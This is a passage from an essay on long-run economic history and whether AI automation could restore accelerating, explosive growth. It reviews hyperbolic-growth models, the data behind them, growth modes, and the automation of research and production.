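If slumps usually end by themselves, a forecast should include some of the rebound. In Roodman's series, the world economy grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BCE, by less than 0.05% a year over the next twelve centuries, and by 0.3% a year in the eleventh century. It did not grow at all between 1200 and 1400, the period that includes the Black Death, but in the fifteenth century it grew faster than it had before the interruption. In his less technical account, Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment, and says it is hard to know whether the current one is permanent or "merely a century-scale pause".

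The ancient and medieval slumps are only two cases, and they differ from the current one. Davidson compares the slumps by how long they lasted and how much the economy grew during them. The current slump is the shortest, at about fifty years, but the economy grew by a factor of 5.4 between 1970 and 2020, compared with 1.7 in the ancient slump and no growth in the medieval one. The amount of growth matters more for a hyperbolic model, in which a larger economy is supposed to grow faster. With B at 0.55, the ancient economy's expansion should have raised its growth rate by about a third, and a plague or the fall of an empire could easily hide an effect that small. The expansion since 1970 should have multiplied the growth rate by about 2.5. Davidson takes this as weak evidence that the current slump has a systematic cause. The economy also has less to recover from now. After the Black Death,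 a smaller population had the same land and most of the same knowledge, so it could regrow quickly, but nothing like that has happened since 1970.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano is more optimistic about a recovery. In *Hyperbolic growth*, he lists how long each doubling of the world economy has taken since the year 0, using DeLong's figures: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20, with the latest doubling taking more than 20. Measured in doublings rather than years, about half of this history is rapid acceleration, and periods of slow acceleration are also common. Christiano concludes that "the smart money" is on the acceleration eventually resuming. In his illustration, a 20-year doubling is followed by doublings of 10, 5, 2 and 1 years, though he has little idea whether this begins in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

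Christiano's sequence is much steeper than Roodman's curve. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, which corresponds to a B of 1. With Roodman's B of 0.55, a 20-year doubling would be followed by doublings of about 14, 9 and 6 years. Christiano's forecast therefore allows for a long delay and then a faster climb, and it could reach explosive growth before the growth multiplier model does, even if the acceleration started decades from now. The earliest of his three start dates looks doubtful, since a ten-year doubling from 2025 would need growth of about 7% a year.

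A commenter on Christiano's post argues that the highest growth rates may already be behind us. The commenter says world growth has fallen from around 6% in 1965 to about 3.5%, although the economy has doubled three times since then. Three doublings had never before passed without an increase in the underlying growth rate.

Comparing single years exaggerates the fall. Averaged over whole doublings, growth fell from 4.7% in 1962–1977 to 3.1% in the next doubling, then rose to 3.7% in the latest, so it is about a fifth below its peak rather than almost half. The latest doubling was also faster than the one before it in Roodman's series, but not in Christiano's list, so the direction of recent change depends on the data. The comparison with earlier history still counts against the hyperbola, because two doublings at Roodman's B should have raised growth from 4.7% to about 10%. AI Impacts, which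 found a similar scale effect in DeLong's data, also notes that the acceleration has reversed over the last fifty years, but leaves open whether the long trend or the recent one deserves more weight.

Economists mostly expect the recent trend to continue. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Magnus Vinding cites a review of long-range projections which concluded that growth will probably keep declining in most countries over the coming decades. This is less independent evidence than it seems, because Davidson found that the models behind such projections used only data from after 1900, often only from after 1950, and typically assumed that technology would keep advancing at a constant rate. The projections are a sensible guide to what happens if the slump continues, but they don't show how likely it is to end.

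### A century of steady growth at the frontier

World economic growth combines frontier growth, which is the growth of output per person in the technologically leading countries, and catch-up growth, which comes from other countries adopting what the leaders already use. Catch-up growth can raise the world total for decades, but it ends once those countries have caught up, so the world economy can't keep accelerating unless frontier growth speeds up.

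Growth at the frontier, in the leading economies, stopped accelerating long before 1970. Davidson found clear acceleration in output data for the United States, England and France that begin in 1700 or 1800, but hardly any in data that begin around 1900. The frontier slump has lasted about 120 years, compared with 50 for the slump in GWP, and output grew ten to fifteenfold during it, compared with fivefold. Davidson judges that it departs from the hyperbolic trend two to three times as much as the GWP slump does. Leading countries have also spent a rising share of their income on research, and more countries have joined them. Roodman's model assumes that the share of output invested stays constant, so by its logic these changes should have made frontier growth accelerate even more than the increase in output alone would suggest.

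Roodman also tested his model on frontier growth, using France to represent the leading countries because its records are unusually good. The fit gives a B of 0.945, much higher than for GWP, and a median explosion date of 2065. That date is very uncertain, with a standard error of 43 years. Every observation after 1870 falls below the model's median prediction, most of them between the 20th and 35th percentiles.

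The French fit overpredicts recent growth even more than the world fit does. At France's 2019 income, the fitted equation gives growth in income per head of about 3% a year, but actual growth since 2000 has averaged 0.7%. Under the formula 1/(B·g), starting from 3% growth puts the explosion about 35 years after 2019, which is close to Roodman's median after allowing for random shocks. Starting from 0.7% puts it about 150 years after 2019, more than a century later.

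One could reply that progress at the frontier comes in spurts, because some inventions lead to many others and some don't, and that catch-up growth fills the gaps. The century of steady growth would then be a lull between two spurts. Davidson thinks this is possible, but it undermines the forecast. World output would follow a smooth curve only if catch-up growth happened to offset the uneven progress at the frontier, and there would be no particular reason to expect the next spurt by 2043, or even this century.

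Frontier growth has been slow for so long that chance is a poor explanation, so a forecast that jumps straight to 7% is hard to justify. But if the slump has a systematic cause, it will end when that cause does. Many economists point to falling birth rates, which AI workers might in effect reverse. Davidson suggests that someone who expects AI to start raising growth in three decades should add thirty years to the growth multiplier model's median of 2082, which gives about 2110. The timing formula gives nearly the same date, 2105, if growth stays at 3% until 2050 and then starts to climb with B at 0.55.

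Both calculations assume that AI lets growth start rising again but doesn't make up for any of the slump. If AI removed the cause of the slump completely, growth could return to the rate that the economy's size implies. By 2050, after thirty years of 3% growth, the economy would be 2.4 times as large as in 2020, and Roodman's equation implies growth of almost 12% at that size. Growth would then reach 30% about ten years later, around 2060. Full, immediate recovery and no recovery at all are both extreme assumptions, and the dates they give for 30% growth are 45 years apart, even though AI starts to raise growth in the same year in both cases.

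## Did growth really accelerate smoothly, or in a few jumps?

The forecasts so far all rely on historical data in which growth rose with the size of the economy for thousands of years. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, reviewed the evidence for that long rise and found very little. Nobody disputes that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thinks this may have been a single shift to faster growth, spread over a few centuries, rather than the continuation of a much older trend. Davidson agrees that accurate data, if we had them, might show roughly constant growth from 5000 BCE to 1600.

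### Guesswork before 1500

Published estimates of ancient population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is not strong evidence of accuracy, because the estimates are not independent. Roodman explains that authors copied and adjusted one another's numbers, adding information from ancient censuses and from studies of how many people a given kind of farming could support. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what he believes is their origin, a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

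Early incomes are even harder to estimate. DeLong inferred them from population growth, using a relationship that held between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War. According to Roodman, DeLong's estimates show average income rising by about a fifth between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison's later estimates show it falling slightly.

Roodman takes his error ranges from a database built for climate modelling: 5% either way in 1900, 25% in 1700, 75% in the year 1 and 100% in 10,000 BCE. Errors this large can erase the ancient acceleration but not the modern one. Christiano, in a comment on Garfinkel's post, points out that the case for acceleration before 1500 depends heavily on the population in the year 1. If that estimate is too low, growth was faster before the year 1 than it appears, and slower afterwards. The table changes only the year 1 figure in Roodman's series.

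| GWP in the year 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 | Yearly growth, 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% lower | 0.025% | 0.18% |
| Roodman's figure, $78 billion | 0.039% | 0.084% |
| 75% higher | 0.044% | 0.046% |

At one end of the range growth rises sevenfold, and at the other it hardly rises at all.

### What Garfinkel tested

Garfinkel fitted the equation

growth rate of population = a·P^b

to the standard estimates, where P is population and b plays the same role as B. He started in 10,000 BCE and added one observation at a time. Until about 1750, b is not clearly above zero, although it is clearly below 1. With data up to 1700, it lies somewhere between about −0.2 and 0.5.

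The result depends somewhat on the method. When Garfinkel gives longer intervals more weight, b is clearly above zero for most of the record, but mainly because of one observation, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without it, b is again not clearly above zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution. He also finds that an exponential fits better than a hyperbola with b equal to 1 between 5000 BCE and a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution. If the comparison starts in 10,000 BCE, both fit about equally badly.

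Garfinkel then looked for evidence that doesn't depend on the standard estimates. Archaeologists radiocarbon-date human remains, charcoal and other deposits, and use the number from each period as a rough guide to population. Most of the regional graphs show short, steep surges, often attributed to the start of intensive farming, and in many of them the population then stays flat or declines. Averaged over the few thousand years around a surge, growth was about as fast as the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500. This looks more like a series of jumps than a smooth climb, but Garfinkel worked from published graphs and did no statistical analysis of his own. He thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon counts are useless for this question. Christiano doubts that they can track population at all when people are also changing how they live and what they leave behind.

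The genetic evidence seems weaker. A commenter explained that geneticists estimate an "effective" population size, which can fall while the real population grows quickly, for instance when one tribe wipes out and replaces another. Garfinkel conceded that the genetic studies probably provide little evidence about growth.

Roodman replied in the comments that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong value of B. Garfinkel had tested whether the growth rate is proportional to size, which means B = 1. But any B above zero sends output to infinity in finite time, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. Evidence that B is less than 1 therefore counts against Kremer's simplest model but not against an explosion. Garfinkel agreed that whether B exceeds zero matters more. He had begun by testing B = 1 and had only partly rewritten the document.

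Garfinkel's regression bears on that question but doesn't settle it. The range for data up to 1700 includes zero and stops just short of Roodman's value, so the early figures are barely enough to distinguish exponential growth from a moderate hyperbola. Garfinkel gives the regression little weight because the data are so poor.

Roodman also objects to how most of this literature treats errors. Any curve fits any history if the errors can take any values, so a proper test has to specify how they should behave. Roodman notes that Kremer checked whether his errors were random, but that most of the literature, including Garfinkel's document, compares curves without a clear standard of fit. The criticism is fair, though Roodman's own model fails the check for random errors.

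### Why bad data barely move the forecast

Errors in the ancient figures move Roodman's explosion date by only a few years, because the forecast depends mainly on ancient growth having been far slower than modern growth. No plausible error changes that, since an economy growing at a constant 3% a year from 10,000 BCE would have reached today's size in under four centuries.

An example from Garfinkel shows why this robustness does little to support the hyperbolic model. Suppose an economy doesn't grow before 1700 and then grows at a steady 2% a year, and its size never affects its growth. A hyperbolic equation fitted to its history would still give a B clearly above zero, because the economy was larger in the period when it grew faster. Extended forward, the fitted curve would predict explosive growth, even though actual growth would stay at 2%.

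A smooth acceleration and a single jump can both produce a forecast of explosive growth, but the forecast date deserves much confidence only if the acceleration was smooth. The evidence for that has to come from the centuries with the least reliable data. Davidson therefore concludes that uncertainty in the data barely changes the model's forecast but does reduce how much we should trust it. He adds that income per head, for the world or for the leading countries, fits the smooth account less well than gross world product (GWP) does.

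Leaving out the doubtful centuries has a much larger effect than altering them. When Davidson refit Roodman's model to shorter series, explosive growth by 2100 remained more likely than not if the data began in 1300 or earlier, but not if they began in 1600. The probability is barely above 50% for the series from 1300, which still includes two centuries of figures from before 1500. Every version predicts explosive growth eventually, but so would a fit to Garfinkel's imaginary economy.

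### Five isolated regions

Separate continents could in principle provide independent tests, because each would have its own growth history. Roodman considered this but decided the data were too thin. His main source has only seven population estimates for the Americas up to 1500, and Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that studying it alone changes little.

Kremer's comparison of isolated societies is a cruder test that needs only a ranking. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut five regions off from one another: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. Davidson reports that their levels of technology in 1500 followed exactly the order of their populations in 10,000 BCE. Kremer's feedback loop between people and ideas predicts this match, which a random order would have only a 1 in 120 chance of producing.

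There are other explanations, however. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have started with more plants and animals suitable for domestication than Australia, which might be enough to explain why farming came later to Australia. A large landmass tends to have both more people and more species, so we can't separate the two causes with only five regions. Roodman also cites Jared Diamond's argument that Africa's mainly north–south orientation created ecological barriers to the spread of innovations and long isolated sub-Saharan Africa from Eurasia. If Diamond is right, the Old World was not really one region.

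The ranking supports Kremer's idea that population speeds up innovation. But even if he is right, the ranking doesn't show that growth rose smoothly, because it compares only two dates, twelve thousand years apart.

### The case for a change of regime

Garfinkel points out that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, although China was similarly advanced and had something like thirty times as many people. If population were the main driver of growth, one might expect it to have begun in China. He also finds large differences in modern growth that population size can't explain. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, which suggests that bad institutions can hold growth down for decades and that removing them can suddenly speed it up.

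The sources of growth also seem to have changed. Based on his reading about China, Garfinkel attributes much of its growth between 200 and 1800 to new crops, such as early-ripening rice and later American plants, and to turning marshes and hillsides into farmland. He gives better machines a smaller role. Before people used fossil fuels on a large scale, nearly all energy came from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, which loosely limited how much each person could produce. Easing that limit could raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

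DeLong (2026), in *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, gives figures that partly fit this account. He puts the growth of technology below 3% a century before the year 200, at 8% a century from 800 to 1600, and at 2% a year today. Growth kept one pace for eight centuries and is now about 25 times as fast, which looks like a jump. But the growth rate also more than doubled within the farming age, which a single jump at the Industrial Revolution would not explain.

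Christiano was not persuaded that growth came in a few jumps. He argues that the data since 1500, which are the best available, show growth rising over several centuries, and that a few separate exponentials fit them badly. He also argues that the many differences between farming and industrial societies make a jump less likely, because a jump would require an explanation of why they all changed together. If energy, education, institutions and transport improved at different times, their combined effect on growth would build gradually.

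Garfinkel answers that they did change within the same few centuries, perhaps in a chain reaction. He draws on the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which expanding trade raised English wages, high wages gave people a reason to invent labour-saving machines, and cheap coal made the machines affordable to run. The change then spread to other countries at different speeds, so world growth would rise gradually even if each country went through a fairly sudden transition. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also gave the world's population a one-time boost after 1500.

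They also disagree about how much Britain's lead matters. Christiano thinks a few centuries are noise in a model covering ten thousand years, and that China might well have industrialised some centuries later. Garfinkel says economic historians almost all agree that China was not heading for an industrial revolution soon. He cites an estimate that China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, while income per head fell by about a quarter.

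According to Davidson, most research on very long-run growth is closer to Garfinkel's view because it emphasises a structural change around the Industrial Revolution. Davidson still expects the feedback between people and ideas to be an important part of the explanation. Some models include both, with slow acceleration followed by a structural change. Garfinkel claims only that a jump in growth is about as plausible as a noisy hyperbola.

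### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), by the economist Robin Hanson, models history as a series of jumps in the growth rate. It divides two million years into three modes (hunting, farming and industry), each with its own constant growth rate. The table's numbers come from Hanson's May 2000 draft, which adds the evolution of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

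| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode | Growth during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | about 65,000-fold (brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150-fold | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 240-fold | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145-fold | more than 580-fold so far |

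The late date for industry reflects how Hanson joins the modes. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, the two add up. The transition is sharper for larger values of a and very gradual when a is close to zero. Hanson estimates that a was 2.4 for the transition to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for the transition to industry, which developed alongside farming and helped it. On this account, the industrial transition was only halfway through in 2020, and growth was still accelerating towards a doubling time of six years.

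Hanson's curve misses the historical figures by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Hanson's model has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has about three.

The prehistoric data are also very doubtful. Hanson replaced some old guesses with newer estimates, including one of half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BCE. Roodman checked the calculation behind that estimate and found that its own inputs give 9.65 million.

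Recent growth also fits this model poorly. Halfway through the transition, growth should be the average of the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5% a year, but in 2019 it was 2.9%.

Hanson then calculates that if another mode began and its speed-up matched one of the previous three, the economy would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. At two weeks per doubling, output would grow about 67-million-fold in a year. The close agreement between the three figures doesn't justify much confidence, because they come from only three transitions, one of which involves animal brains. In the abstract of the final paper, Hanson writes that history "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

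The date of the next growth mode is much less certain than its speed. If industry multiplied output by as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If Hanson instead counts how much each mode itself grows while it dominates, the dates are 2067 and 2075, and a comparison with the growth of brains gives 2120. He also refitted the model using only data up to 1900. The refitted model got the industrial doubling time almost exactly right, at 6.4 years, but put the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. It also predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, when actual growth was 37-fold.

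Taken literally, Hanson's equations imply that industry already existed among hunters two million years ago, in quantities too small to notice. Roodman regards this as a weakness, because the model doesn't explain how one mode leads to the next. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson suggests that each mode begins when the previous one reaches an "enabling scale". A city, for example, may need a minimum amount of farming around it.

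If Hanson is right about enabling scale, size still affects growth, but only at certain thresholds. The table implies a B of roughly 0.9, because output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting mode and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times. The step from farming to industry gives about the same value. A smooth line through Hanson's steps would therefore be steeper than Roodman's curve, partly because Hanson's growth rate for industry is higher than the world has reached. Roodman notes that with an endless series of such steps, output would also reach infinity in finite time.

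### How abrupt could another jump be?

If growth moves in jumps, no curve can predict when the next one will come. It might come in ten years, in a thousand, or never. A hyperbolic model could then predict the acceleration decades too early and still show it as far too gradual.

The Industrial Revolution was a jump in growth relative to the size of the economy, even though it was slow in calendar time. In Roodman's series, average growth rose from 0.28% a year in the doubling of output that ended in 1771 to 2.1% in the doubling that ended in 1904. That is a 7.5-fold rise over two doublings, while a smooth model in which growth is proportional to output raised to the power B, with a B of 0.55, would give only a 2.1-fold rise. A similar jump from today's 3% would take growth above 20% by the time the economy had quadrupled.

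A new mode can also grow for a long time before it noticeably changes total output. The economic historian Anton Howes, in a comment on Garfinkel's post, notes that a great improvement in manufacturing around 1300 would hardly have affected total output, because most of the economy was farming. Christiano describes how the same could happen with AI if an automated part of the economy doubled every year or two. Suppose that part starts at 1% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows 3%. Total growth is then 4% in the first year, 15% in the fifth and 37% in the seventh. A hyperbola with B at 0.55 takes about 39 years to climb from 4% to 30%. Christiano thinks the real change would probably be less sudden, because the automated and unautomated parts depend on each other.

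Hanson considers a more extreme case, in which the next mode doubles every 2.3 weeks and arrives as gradually, relative to its own speed, as industry did. The change first becomes noticeable in 2041, a date Hanson chose for illustration, when the growth rate rises by only 6%, for example from 3% to 3.2%. Within six years, output grows by a larger factor than it did between two million BCE and 2040.

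A new mode may not be a hundred times faster than the last. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky says there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern, though he considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess. Karnofsky has argued that AI could cause explosive growth this century, and he thinks his case would be somewhat weaker, but still stand, if history consisted of separate modes. A much smaller jump would still produce explosive growth, because an economy that doubles every two years grows 41% a year, which is above the threshold.

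Rejecting the smooth curve is therefore not a reason to expect slow growth. Garfinkel, who did the most to undermine the curve, suggests asking how likely growth is to jump at least once more, given that it has jumped twice. He thinks a reasonable answer would be above 50%. This is a weaker claim than Roodman's because it doesn't include a date for the jump.

The slow growth since 1970 also matters less if growth comes in jumps and stays roughly constant between them. In Roodman's model, it is a growing shortfall from the predicted path that needs an explanation. In a model with jumps, another thirty years at 3% would be unremarkable and would reveal little about how close the next jump was.

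## Would AI restore the feedback that made growth accelerate?

Kremer's feedback loop between people and ideas broke in the late nineteenth century, when people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they got richer. A hyperbola fitted to growth under the old loop should therefore predict too much growth afterward, as Roodman's does. If AI workers could do the work of the people who were never born, growth might accelerate again, but the timing would depend on progress in AI rather than the size of the economy.

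### Richer people instead of more people

In Western Europe, about two thirds of output growth between 1500 and 1820 went into supporting a larger population, and the rest into raising incomes. Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, report that population growth fell from 40% of output growth between 1820 and 1870 to 20% between 1929 and 1990. They also report that fertility peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875. By the first decade of the twentieth century, the English birth rate among women aged 15 to 44 was 29% lower than in the 1870s. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born just after 1800 to 9.1 years for those born around 1900.

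Galor and Weil think faster technological change caused both the fall in births and the rise in schooling. When technology hardly changes, children can learn all they need by watching their parents. Faster change puts the parents' knowledge out of date and makes schooling more valuable. In their model, a growing population gradually speeds up technological change until parents start to educate their children, who then speed it up further. At first, better technology also makes families rich enough to have more children. Later, parents spend the gains on education instead, and population growth falls.

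In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999), the economist Charles Jones explains the fall through wages. Adults in his model divide their time between work and children. A pay rise for people near subsistence lets them afford more of everything, including children. For people who are already well off, it mainly raises the wages they lose for each hour away from work, so they have fewer children. Death rates fall as consumption rises. With the values Jones fitted, population shrinks slightly at an income of $250 a year, grows 1.8% a year at about $4,500, and stops growing at about $50,000 (in 1990 dollars). The figures for the poorest and richest societies are rough guesses.

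In Galor and Weil's model, the economy settles into sustained growth of income per head. But in Jones's model, long-run income growth is proportional to population growth, so growth rates rise for thousands of years and then decline.

Population is also only part of Jones's explanation for the past. In his simulation, the number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold between 25,000 BCE and the twentieth century. A larger population accounts for a factor of 108, and the help old ideas give to new ones accounts for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from better property rights, by which Jones means the share of output that goes to inventors. Jones set this share outside the model and adjusted it to match the population data, so the factor of 245 partly measures what the feedback loop does not explain.

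Demography does fit the timing of the slowdown fairly well. Frontier growth stopped accelerating around 1900, a generation after births began to fall in the leading countries. Births fell later in poorer countries, which may be one reason GWP growth kept accelerating until about 1970.

### Why growth needs more and more researchers

Once population stops responding to output, technology depends on how many researchers there are and on how hard new ideas are to find. Jones writes this as

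new ideas per year = c·L^λ·A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year, as in Kremer's basic model. If φ is 0, they add the same amount each year. If φ is negative, the amount they add each year shrinks as technology advances.

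Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, c·L^λ/A^(1−φ). As long as φ is below 1, technology can keep growing at a steady percentage only if the number of researchers keeps rising. In the long run,

growth of technology = [λ/(1−φ)] × growth in the number of researchers

The fraction in brackets is the return to research, the percentage by which technology eventually improves if research effort rises permanently by 1%. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate φ at −2.1 for the American economy if λ is 1, which makes the return to research about 0.32. At these values, maintaining the same growth rate takes 8.6 times as many researchers each time technology doubles.

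This matches the last 80 years, in which the number of researchers grew exponentially while growth in output per person stayed roughly constant. Davidson gives about a 75% probability to this kind of explanation of recent steady growth. But the number of researchers can't outgrow the population forever. If it grew no faster than world population does now, technology would eventually improve by less than 0.3% a year. Davidson therefore thinks that without advanced AI, growth is more likely to slow than to stay steady.

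A hyperbolic model that fits the distant past can overstate modern growth because, in the model, every increase in output later enlarges the workforce. Since the demographic transition, increases in output have brought more machines and better-educated workers, but not more workers.

### A test for acceleration

How many of the links in the loop have to work? Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give a condition for hyperbolic growth that one can rearrange into a simple sum:

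share of production + (return to research × share of research) > 1

Both shares refer to accumulable inputs, whose stocks grow when output grows. Before the demographic transition, these included people. Now they are mainly machines and buildings, which economists call capital. AI would again make workers one of these inputs. The table uses 0.32 for the return to research throughout and, for a rich country today, a capital share of one third in both production and research.

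| Economy | Production | Research | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, population grows with output, land earns a third | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Rich country today | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Machines do all research but not production | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Machines do everything, natural resources earn 5% | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.27 |
| Machines do everything, natural resources are no constraint | 1 | 0.32 | 1.32 |

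Today's economy is far below the threshold, so its growth does not accelerate by itself. The farming economy falls just short of it, although on Kremer's account its growth should have accelerated. Returns to research may have been higher in the past, as Jones assumes in his simulation, where φ is 0.5.

Davidson takes seriously the objection that growth stopped accelerating because ideas became much harder to find, and that the fall in births was a coincidence. He concludes that it probably wasn't a coincidence, because in the growth models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had kept growing with output, despite the poor returns to research. The sum supports this conclusion. Natural resources now earn less than 5% of income, so an industrial economy whose population grew with output would have a sum of about 1.27, the same as one run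 by machines. Because population no longer grows with output, today's economy would have a sum of only 0.67 even if the return to research were 1. Davidson still thinks it reasonable to be uncertain about the cause.

### AI workers as a new population

Davidson imagines that Google announces robots able to do any task a person can do, at lower cost. Total labour would then be people plus robots, and the economy could add robots by spending more of its output on them. More output would mean more workers and more ideas, as it did before 1880.

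Ordinary machines don't have this effect. If the world kept producing laptops, output would rise only until there was nobody left to use them. AI that could also do the user's job would remove this limit. In many growth models, the crucial condition is an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour that rises above 1. Roughly, this means that enough machinery, perhaps a great deal, can make up for the absence of any worker.

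An AI workforce could grow much faster than a human one because AI workers don't have to grow up first. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) note that, under the theory in which growth depends on the number of researchers, long-run growth should be close to population growth, and therefore no more than about 3% a year. They also calculate how fast output could grow if technology stood still and the economy kept building AI workers and the equipment they need. The answer depends on the share of income saved and on the cost of enough computing power to do one person's work. They put that cost at about $15,000, assuming that AI software becomes as efficient as the human brain. With a saving rate of 20%, which is normal for a Western country, output would grow about 30% a year.

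This calculation is about a hypothetical AI, and the cost per worker could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If an AI worker cost $150,000, the same formula would give growth of about 6%, which is twice today's rate but far from explosive.

### When machines do everything

If machines can do all the work in production, output is

Y = A·K

where K is the stock of machines, including the computers that run AI, and A is what each machine produces in a year. If the economy reinvests a fraction s of its output, and wear and tear is small enough to ignore, the stock of machines grows at the rate s·A. There are no diminishing returns to building more machines, because each new machine comes with its own operator.

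With technology fixed, this economy grows exponentially, and better technology raises its growth rate. If technology (A) doubles, each machine helps build twice as many new machines per year, so the growth rate doubles too.

If machines also do the research, K replaces L in Jones's equation. Even if technology stood still, the number of machine researchers would grow exponentially, which is enough for steady technological progress in that equation. That progress then makes the workforce grow faster than exponentially. Growth therefore accelerates however quickly ideas get harder to find, although the difficulty slows the acceleration. Production alone contributes 1 to the sum above, so any positive return to research is enough to make growth accelerate.

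The same equations show how steep the acceleration would be. Doubling the growth rate requires doubling A. With φ at −2.1, maintaining the old pace of research then takes 8.6 times as many machines, and doubling the pace takes about 17 times as many. Each machine also produces twice as much, so output is about 34 times as high. This corresponds to a scale effect (B) of about 0.2, well below Roodman's 0.55, at which the growth rate doubles each time output grows 3.5-fold. If ideas were as easy to find everywhere as in computer hardware, where Bloom and colleagues put φ at 0.8, B would be about 0.45.

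These are long-run values. Growth would probably rise faster at first, because the number of researchers would jump when machines took over research. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing power of these chips has been doubling about every ten months.

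The result also doesn't depend on perfect automation. Erdil and Besiroglu find that, with a return to research of 0.32, growth is hyperbolic as long as accumulable inputs contribute at least 0.68 to the sum on the production side. People also wouldn't have to keep saving at today's rate. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people trade present consumption for future consumption, saving wouldn't fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration.

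But not every economist accepts Jones's equation. If discoveries have to happen one after another, adding researchers hardly helps beyond some point. The number of researchers could then rise forever without technology growing faster than, say, 1% a year. Growth would still accelerate in a fully automated economy, since it is proportional to A, but the growth rate would take 70 years to double. Trammell and Korinek point out that the data can't easily rule this out. Bloom and colleagues estimate the ratio of λ to 1−φ, which could be the same whether both are large or both are close to zero.

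### When machines only do the research

AI could master research before it can build houses or care for the sick. If production still needs people, output grows in line with technology, and so does the number of machines available for research. Doubling technology then doubles research effort. Growth accelerates if ideas have become less than twice as hard to find in the meantime, which means that the return to research has to be above 1. (If machines can partly replace workers in production, as in the table, about two thirds is enough.)

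Estimates of this return differ enormously between fields:

| Field | φ, if λ is 1 | Return to research | Research effort needed to keep pace after each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole American economy | −2.1 | 0.32 | 8.6 times as much |
| Computer hardware | 0.8 | 5 | 1.15 times as much |
| AI software | above 0 | above 1 | less than twice as much |

With the figure for the whole economy, automating research would not cause explosive growth. After a temporary surge, technology would grow half as fast as population instead of a third as fast. The surge could still be large, and it might produce the machines that automate everything else.

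The hardware figure comes from Moore's law, the doubling of chip efficiency about every 18 months. The number of people working on chips has grown only a fifth as fast as efficiency. The software figure comes from a review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. It found that the computing power needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has not quite doubled.

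Both figures could be too high, because they assume that all of a field's progress comes from its own researchers. Chipmakers also benefit from advances in optics and chemistry, and AI researchers benefit from faster chips. AI progress may also depend on data about how people do their jobs, which a million virtual researchers couldn't produce by reasoning alone. If that data only accumulates as the rest of the economy grows, a shortage of it will eventually hold research back.

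The figure for the whole economy, however, could be too low for AI researchers. As research has expanded, it has drawn in less able people, which makes ideas look harder to find than they are. Lukas Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu correct for this and get a return of about 0.6. AI research could expand without this drop in ability, because developers could run as many copies of their best model as their chips allow. A return of 0.6 would bring the research-only economy in the earlier table to 0.93, still slightly below the threshold.

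A field with high returns also can't drive the whole economy unless its products are useful elsewhere. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* therefore considers only AI progress itself, and treats three feedback loops separately. It gives about a 50% chance that AI improving its own software would be enough to make AI progress accelerate, 65% for AI designing better chips, and 80% for AI producing more chips. In practice, all three loops would operate at once, alongside growth in the rest of the economy.

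### Why 13% automation might be enough

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek model these loops together in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They treat the economy as a network in which progress in one field speeds up research in others. Their model has separate research efforts for AI software, computer hardware and the technology of the rest of the economy, and a sector that produces goods and services. In each, AI can do some share of the tasks that people do now.

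Two kinds of feedback connect the sectors. One is technological: for example, better chips run more AI researchers, who design better chips. The other is economic, as higher output pays for more chips and research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh diminishing returns. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that this happens when each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Whether that condition holds depends on labour's share of income, how quickly returns diminish in each research field, and what share of tasks AI does in each sector.

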